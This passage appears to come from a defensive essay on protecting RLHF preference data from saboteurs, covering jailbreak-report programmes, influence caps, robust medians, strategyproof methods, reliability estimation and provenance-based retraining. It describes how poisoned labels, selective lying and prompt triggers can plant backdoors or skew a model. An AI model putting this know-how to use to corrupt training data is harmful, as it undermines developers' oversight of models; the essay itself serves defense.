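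A dishonest person could follow those rules until they found something useful, but a safe harbour gives them no new access to the model. Without a safe harbour, the threat of suspension may deter honest researchers more than dishonest ones. It probably matters little to someone who can open another account, but it matters much more to a university researcher who works under their own name and needs the account for other projects.

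*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It calls for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of problems, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing matters because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If the finder has signed one company's non-disclosure agreement, the others may never hear about it.

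The companies have since widened some of their channels. OpenAI's public programme accepts safety problems that are not ordinary security vulnerabilities. Anthropic once ran an invitation-only bounty and now takes applications. Researchers can also submit cybersecurity jailbreaks to Anthropic for review. But the companies still handle the most dangerous biological jailbreaks in private programmes, where they decide who may test, what counts as a flaw and when anyone may talk about it.

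### Open reporting with restricted access

A company could let anyone send a report while giving special access only to people it has vetted. In July 2026, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, announced a version of this for its bug bounty. Its public programme pays from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Good researchers can move up to a VIP programme with higher rewards and more attention from staff.

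GitHub also requires public reporters to reach a minimum "signal" on HackerOne, a score based on how often their earlier reports were valid. This should work better than banning people, because a banned person who opens a new account would have no record of valid reports on it. But it may also turn away a newcomer whose first report is valid.

An AI company could rely more on rerunning reported jailbreaks. Anyone could submit one with the exact prompt and the model version. Software would run the prompt 20 times, and a person would review only the reports whose prompts had produced something suspicious. Checking 10,000 reports this way would take 200,000 model answers, which is little for a company that serves millions of people. Only vetted testers would receive the harmful questions, early versions of a model, or models with weaker safeguards.

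This would screen out invented reports before anyone spent time on them. It would also let the company hear from people who lack the right affiliation, without giving impostors special access just for opening an account. But the 20 reruns would miss some rare flaws. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time would have an 82% chance of producing none in 20 tries.

Some threats would remain. Automatic reruns would not reduce a flood of accurate reports or settle arguments about severity. A vetted tester could still hide a flaw, although with more people looking, someone else would be more likely to report it. No reporting system can stop a person from publishing a jailbreak instead of sending it in.

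OpenAI's public programme also accepts reports of ways to get around bans, defeat controls on automation or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account. Someone who finds a flaw in one of these gates can therefore report it without first passing the vetting for a private programme.

The design still has to handle a stranger who has already found a biological jailbreak. If the company vets people before they may report, the stranger must apply, wait and perhaps be rejected while the flaw remains open. The company could instead accept the report through an encrypted channel, start on a fix and then decide whether to pay the sender or invite them to do more testing. It would learn about the flaw sooner, and since the sender already knows the jailbreak, accepting the report would reveal nothing new to them.

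## Limiting the influence of each admitted contributor

Some impostors will get past identity checks, and some qualified people will lie, so a developer also needs protection against dishonest contributors it has admitted. One approach is to limit each contributor's *influence*, meaning how much the result changes when only that person's contributions change. The result might be a model's rank, a reward model's score for an answer or a chatbot's behaviour.

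*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) requires that removing any one voter from a voting system change each final score by no more than a chosen amount, L. F dishonest voters can therefore move a score by at most F × L, whatever they submit. The limit applies to every voter, so the operator does not have to identify the dishonest ones.

### Caps on each person's share

The simplest limit is a cap on how many labels one person may supply. In the earlier example of 200 annotators, each judged 500 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total. Without a cap, someone who rushed through 5,000 comparisons would supply 5% of the total, about the share that changed a finished chatbot in several poisoning experiments.

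A cap on each person's share of the whole dataset can still let one person dominate a small subject. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern a particular medicine, and one annotator judges 60 of them. That annotator has supplied only 0.06% of the dataset but 60% of the comparisons about the medicine. To prevent this, the developer could also cap each person's share of each subject, or assign comparisons at random.

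A cap on labels also does not directly limit how far the model moves. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit meant to keep people's data secret, comes closer. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply it to all of an annotator's preference labels at once. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ only in one annotator's labels. For any set of outcomes O, the training method M must satisfy

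P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

where the developer chooses the small numbers ε and δ. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an outcome that has a 1% chance when the annotator is honest has at most a 2.7% chance when the annotator lies. The limit weakens quickly for groups. Three colluding annotators could raise the chance to 20%, and for five the formula gives no protection.

One way to meet this requirement is to flip some labels at random before training, but this loses too much information when each person supplies many labels. With ε at 1 and one label per person, 73% of the labels stay unchanged. With 500 labels per person, only 50.05% do, so the data are almost pure noise. The researchers' method instead averages each annotator's effect on the training step, removes outliers and adds noise.

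The method was designed for privacy and was tested on summarization and on controlling the sentiment of generated text, not on sabotage. The guarantee also covers only the labels, so an annotator who writes prompts could still put a trigger in the prompts.

### Several labels for the same comparison

A developer could show every comparison to three annotators and accept the majority's choice. The dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned used only one annotator per comparison. With three, someone who marked a harmful answer as better would succeed only if another annotator agreed, either as an accomplice or by honest judgment.

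Suppose each honest annotator picks the better answer 84% of the time. Two of them would then agree about 73% of the time, as OpenAI's annotators did. A saboteur who is the only judge of a comparison always produces a false label. If two honest annotators also judge it, they outvote the saboteur about 70% of the time. Three honest annotators would produce a correct majority 93% of the time, so the saboteur still does considerable damage on difficult comparisons.

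Collecting three labels per comparison triples the labeling cost or, on a fixed budget, leaves the developer with a third as many comparisons. The developer can spend less by buying extra labels only where needed. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes an earlier method for images that collects labels for each one until the answer is certain enough or the cost reaches a limit. But two colluding annotators could make a wrong answer look certain and end the collection early.

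The labels also have to be independent. If three annotators consult the same chatbot, or one person owns all three accounts, the developer pays three times for one opinion. Getting several user ratings of the same reply is harder because each conversation usually has only one user. A company could ask paid annotators to judge a sample of rated replies, but the annotators would have to read private conversations.

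### The median and where it fails

When people give scores instead of choosing between two answers, a developer can reduce the effect of extreme scores by using the median, which is the middle score when they are sorted. Suppose four honest people score an answer 6, 6, 7 and 7, and a dishonest person gives it −20. The mean falls from 6.5 to 1.2, but the median falls only to 6. The table shows the effect of adding more false scores of −20 to the same four honest ones.

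| False scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | −4.9 | 6 |
| 4 | −6.8 | −7 |
| 5 | −8.2 | −20 |

The median fails once attackers supply half the scores. One person with five accounts can outvote four honest people with one each, so the median, like a cap or a majority vote, still needs a gate that stops people from opening several accounts.

Attackers can also become a majority on an item that few people have rated. If a saboteur is the only person to score an obscure answer, the saboteur's score is the median. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the median meets their requirement, and they propose a modified median. It is the number z that makes

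z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − each score|

as small as possible. The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards zero, which serves as a neutral starting score.

With L set to 1, a saboteur who is the only voter and gives −20 can lower the result only to −1. But the same limit means that four honest scores of 6, 6, 7 and 7 produce a result of 4, and adding the −20 reduces it to 3. With ten honest voters, half giving 6 and half giving 7, the result is 6. The method therefore protects items with few voters by keeping their results closer to zero until more people have voted.

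Preference labels have only two possible values, so nobody can submit an extreme value, and the median of several labels is the majority choice. The median is more useful if the developer first estimates each annotator's preferences as numbers, because an annotator could then exaggerate them.

### Annotators who want the model to suit them

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators, red-teamers and users as an electorate whose members may want to steer the model. Voting theorists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to preference labels. A training method is strategyproof if, for every annotator i,

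E[J_i(π(D_i*, D_−i))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D_−i))]

Here J_i measures how well a model suits annotator i, and π is the model that training produces from the labels in brackets. D_i* stands for i's honest labels, D̃_i for labels based on false preferences, and D_−i for everyone else's labels. E is the average over random outcomes. The inequality must hold for every set of false preferences and any labels the others send.

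The researchers prove that two existing methods for annotators with different preferences fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare uses cautious estimates and aims for the highest average satisfaction, while MaxMin-RLHF tries to make the least satisfied annotator as satisfied as possible.

An example based on one in their proofs shows how someone can manipulate an average. One annotator cares only about brevity, and another cares only about warmth. The developer has to choose between two styles:

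| Style | Brevity | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first annotator lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Curt | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

If both are honest, the balanced style wins. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the balanced style appears worthless to them, and the curt style wins. The first annotator's real satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, while the other's falls from ½ to zero. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make Pessimistic Social Welfare produce an almost arbitrarily bad result.

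Removing every incentive to lie can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators. With 200 annotators, that is at most 0.5%, however many labels each supplies. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person ignores everyone else, and the two options may be ones that nobody likes.

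Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by accepting a small incentive to lie and adding assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each annotator's labels.
2. Calculate a range of plausible values around each fit, since the labels leave some uncertainty.
3. Take the median across annotators for each parameter, using every combination of plausible values.
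4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

An annotator whose value is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Some incentive to lie remains because the fits are uncertain. The most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where n is the number of labels per annotator and d is the number of features in the reward function. The factor κ is smaller when the annotator's comparisons cover more of what the model might do. Four times as many labels would halve the possible gain.

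The loss in quality is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a similar coverage factor. Adding annotators (k) reduces the first term but increases the second, so doubling their number requires four times as many labels from each person (n) to keep the second term the same.

The algorithm assumes that every annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that training can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption fails in the brevity example because the briefer styles available are also less warm. Such trade-offs are common in real chatbots, since a longer answer can include more detail but takes longer to read.

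Ordinary RLHF may be less open to this kind of manipulation than the worst case suggests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF comes close to a strategyproof voting rule when annotators have clear preferences on every question the model will face. Lying may therefore be useful mainly when annotators are undecided.

The discussion so far concerns annotators who want a model that suits them, but a saboteur wants the model to fail. Under a strategyproof method, a saboteur gains nothing by hiding that wish, but the method still counts it as a preference like any other. The median gives some protection because it limits influence, rather than because it removes the incentive to lie. Saboteurs in the minority cannot push a parameter outside the range of the honest annotators' values.

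### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Instead of limiting everyone equally, a developer can try to give dishonest people less weight. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores of the items, without using gold questions. They add a reliability value β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(the annotator prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

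If A scores two points more than B, an annotator with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time. Someone who clicks at random has β = 0 and picks A half the time. Someone who consistently reverses their answers has β = −1 and picks A 12% of the time. The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and estimating β. It also learns from annotators with a negative β by treating their labels as reversed.

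The formula cannot determine which side is honest, because changing the sign of every score and every β leaves the predicted labels the same. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) settles this by trusting everyone equally at the start, which lets the larger side decide. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed every preference, the method learned the right scores in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed their preferences, it learned the opposite scores every time. With equal numbers, the result was close to chance. A few gold questions could help identify the honest side, unless the attackers answered those honestly.

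This method also handles selective liars poorly. When a simulated adversary reversed its preferences only some of the time, its estimated trust was near zero or slightly positive, so the method did not learn to reverse its labels. Someone who lied on only 5% of tasks would probably remain highly trusted. These experiments used simulated annotators who judged robot movements or abstract data, not chatbot answers.

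A contributor's reliability can also change over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a system meant to give workers more long-term influence or pay if they are truthful. This should discourage workers who want influence or money from lying, but it would not stop a saboteur who is willing to be truthful until they have gained influence.

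### Discounting the most influential comparisons

Some defences do not need to know who supplied a label. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose one in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They had earlier found that, in a simplified form of DPO, reversing a given label always has the same effect on the training step, so they can calculate which labels would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. If the developer expects at most K false labels, the method removes or gives less weight to the K comparisons with the largest possible effect.

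The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them with reversed labels. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the most influential labels, removing those comparisons reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker with a specific target, the improvement was much smaller. Holding the model close to its starting point gave a distance of 0.130, and also removing comparisons reduced it to 0.118.

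Yang and colleagues call the 30% attack a severe stress test. Under smaller attacks, discarding good data could do more harm than the false labels. This is a serious drawback, because many of the poisoning attacks on language models needed 5% of the labels or less. The guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates K, and it covers only models that score each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features.

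*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a system that receives one new comparison per round and gives less weight to uncertain ones. The paper proves an upper limit on how far the system falls short, in total, of the best possible behaviour. The part of this limit due to false labels grows in proportion to their number but not with the number of rounds, so the average harm per round from a fixed number of false labels shrinks as honest ones arrive. The proof assumes simple rewards and a system whose behaviour the developer already understands, so it does not show whether more honest data would protect a chatbot from a backdoor.

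### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

In most poisoning experiments, the attacker corrupts the dataset once, before training starts. When a company keeps updating its model on new feedback, attackers can see the effect of their contributions and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a limit on the harm such an attacker can do, even one who sees the model after every update.

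Their simplest example estimates an average from a stream of numbers. Each new number z changes the estimate θ as follows:

new θ = (1 − η) × old θ + η × z

The learning rate η controls how far each number moves the estimate. If η is 0.01, a false value 10 units from the current estimate moves it by 0.1. An attacker who watches the estimate can wait until it drifts by chance and then push it further in the same direction.

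The researchers assume that each new item has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker and that there is a limit on how extreme it can be. They then calculate an upper limit on the long-run average error that holds whatever the attacker does. A developer can use this upper limit to balance accuracy against safety when choosing training settings such as the learning rate, the amount of random noise and a constant pull towards zero. The researchers did this for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which make decisions using a weighted sum of an item's features.

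They also tested the approach on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, then trained a reward model that was a weighted sum of those numbers. Poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable to attack, and better ones lowered the guaranteed limit on the damage an attack could do.

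This is still far from a guarantee for a chatbot. The researchers kept BERT itself fixed during training and did not use the reward model to train a language model. A limit on a reward model's errors would not directly limit the chatbot's behaviour, since *RLHFPoison* found that a small change in a reward model could make answers much longer. The attackers in the experiments tried to cause errors on ordinary data, so the results do not rule out a backdoor. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning, which large language models use, to future work.

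### Removing an impostor's work

If a developer discovers an impostor after training, it needs to know which contributions came from that person. A *provenance record* keeps this information with each contribution. Shejole and colleagues store the most basic version, which lists the winning item, the losing item and the worker's ID. A more useful record would also include the date, the project and every model trained on the label.

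The date of each label matters because accounts change hands. If the original owner sold an account in March, the developer can keep the labels from before the sale and remove the later ones. Without dates, the developer has to discard all of the account's labels or guess which ones to keep.

Deleting a contributor's labels from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to retrain the reward model without those labels, then return to a copy of the chatbot saved before it was trained with the old reward model and repeat the later stages. With DPO, the developer returns to the copy saved before preference training. Retraining from a saved copy takes much less computation than starting from nothing, but it is possible only if the developer kept the right copy.

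The same records can help find the source of a problem. A developer could divide 200 annotators into 20 groups of ten and train 20 reward models, each without one group's labels. If the suspicious behaviour disappeared when one group's labels were left out, the developer could investigate those ten people. This method measures influence almost exactly as Allouah and colleagues define it, but it works only if the developer already knows which behaviour to look for.

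A developer who checks only a reward model's accuracy could misjudge how much harm false labels have done or whether removing them has helped. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Corrupting about 16% of the labels for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The models' accuracy did not change in step with this gap.

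Retraining also cannot undo everything:

- Users may already have acted on bad answers.
- If the company published the model, other people may keep using their copies.
- The company may have trained later models on text the damaged model wrote.
- Honest annotators may have spent months comparing the damaged model's answers, and those comparisons may be less useful for the repaired one.
- The impostor still knows any confidential instructions or unreleased answers they saw.

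Provenance records conflict with some privacy protections. Anthropic, for example, unlinks feedback from user IDs, which would make it hard to remove one person's ratings later. A company could replace each ID with a random code and store the key separately, so that staff who work with the ratings see only the code. The pseudonym from a personhood credential could also serve as the code. But keeping any link creates some risk that someone will misuse or steal it.

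### Rare expertise and minority preferences

The main objection to limiting unusual contributions is that some of the most valuable ones are unusual. Suppose two annotators prefer a fluent answer about a medicine, but a third, a toxicologist, rejects it because the dose is dangerous. Majority voting discards the only correct label. The toxicologist, unlike a careless worker, can't avoid being outvoted by taking more care.

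Minority preferences can disappear in the same way. If 20% of annotators prefer a blunter style, that style will win about 20% of comparisons in a dataset with one label per comparison. With three labels and majority voting, the share falls to about 10%, and with nine it falls to 2%. The methods that estimate reliability may even count a sincere opinion as evidence for the opposite view, because on a project about one disputed subject, someone who consistently disagrees with the majority looks the same as someone who reverses every answer.

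Part of the answer is to cap how many labels each person can contribute, whatever they choose. A cap of 500 applies equally to the toxicologist, the minority and the saboteur. A developer can also keep all three labels for a comparison instead of only the majority's choice, so that the training data still reflect the 20%. This also keeps a saboteur's labels, but only up to the cap.

Limits can also loosen as more people take part. Allouah and colleagues propose a second method that pulls outlying scores closer to the centre, then takes the mean. The distance a score may lie from the centre grows with the number of voters. If honest scores lie between −10 and 10 and L is 1, the method gives the ordinary mean once 80 people have voted, and every honest score counts in full. This helps people with minority views on questions that draw many voters, but it doesn't help a lone expert on an obscure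 question.

MaxMin-RLHF protects minorities more by concentrating on the least satisfied annotator. But people can manipulate it, and a saboteur who pretended to be very dissatisfied might gain more influence than under an ordinary average.

When annotators disagree on a specialist question, the developer could ask for a review instead of taking a vote. If one of three annotators objects to a dose, the developer can send the comparison to a panel of toxicologists and use the panel's majority decision. The panel would then consider a lone expert's warning, but it will be small. Three impostors could control a panel of five, so the developer has to check panelists' identities and credentials more carefully than those of ordinary annotators.
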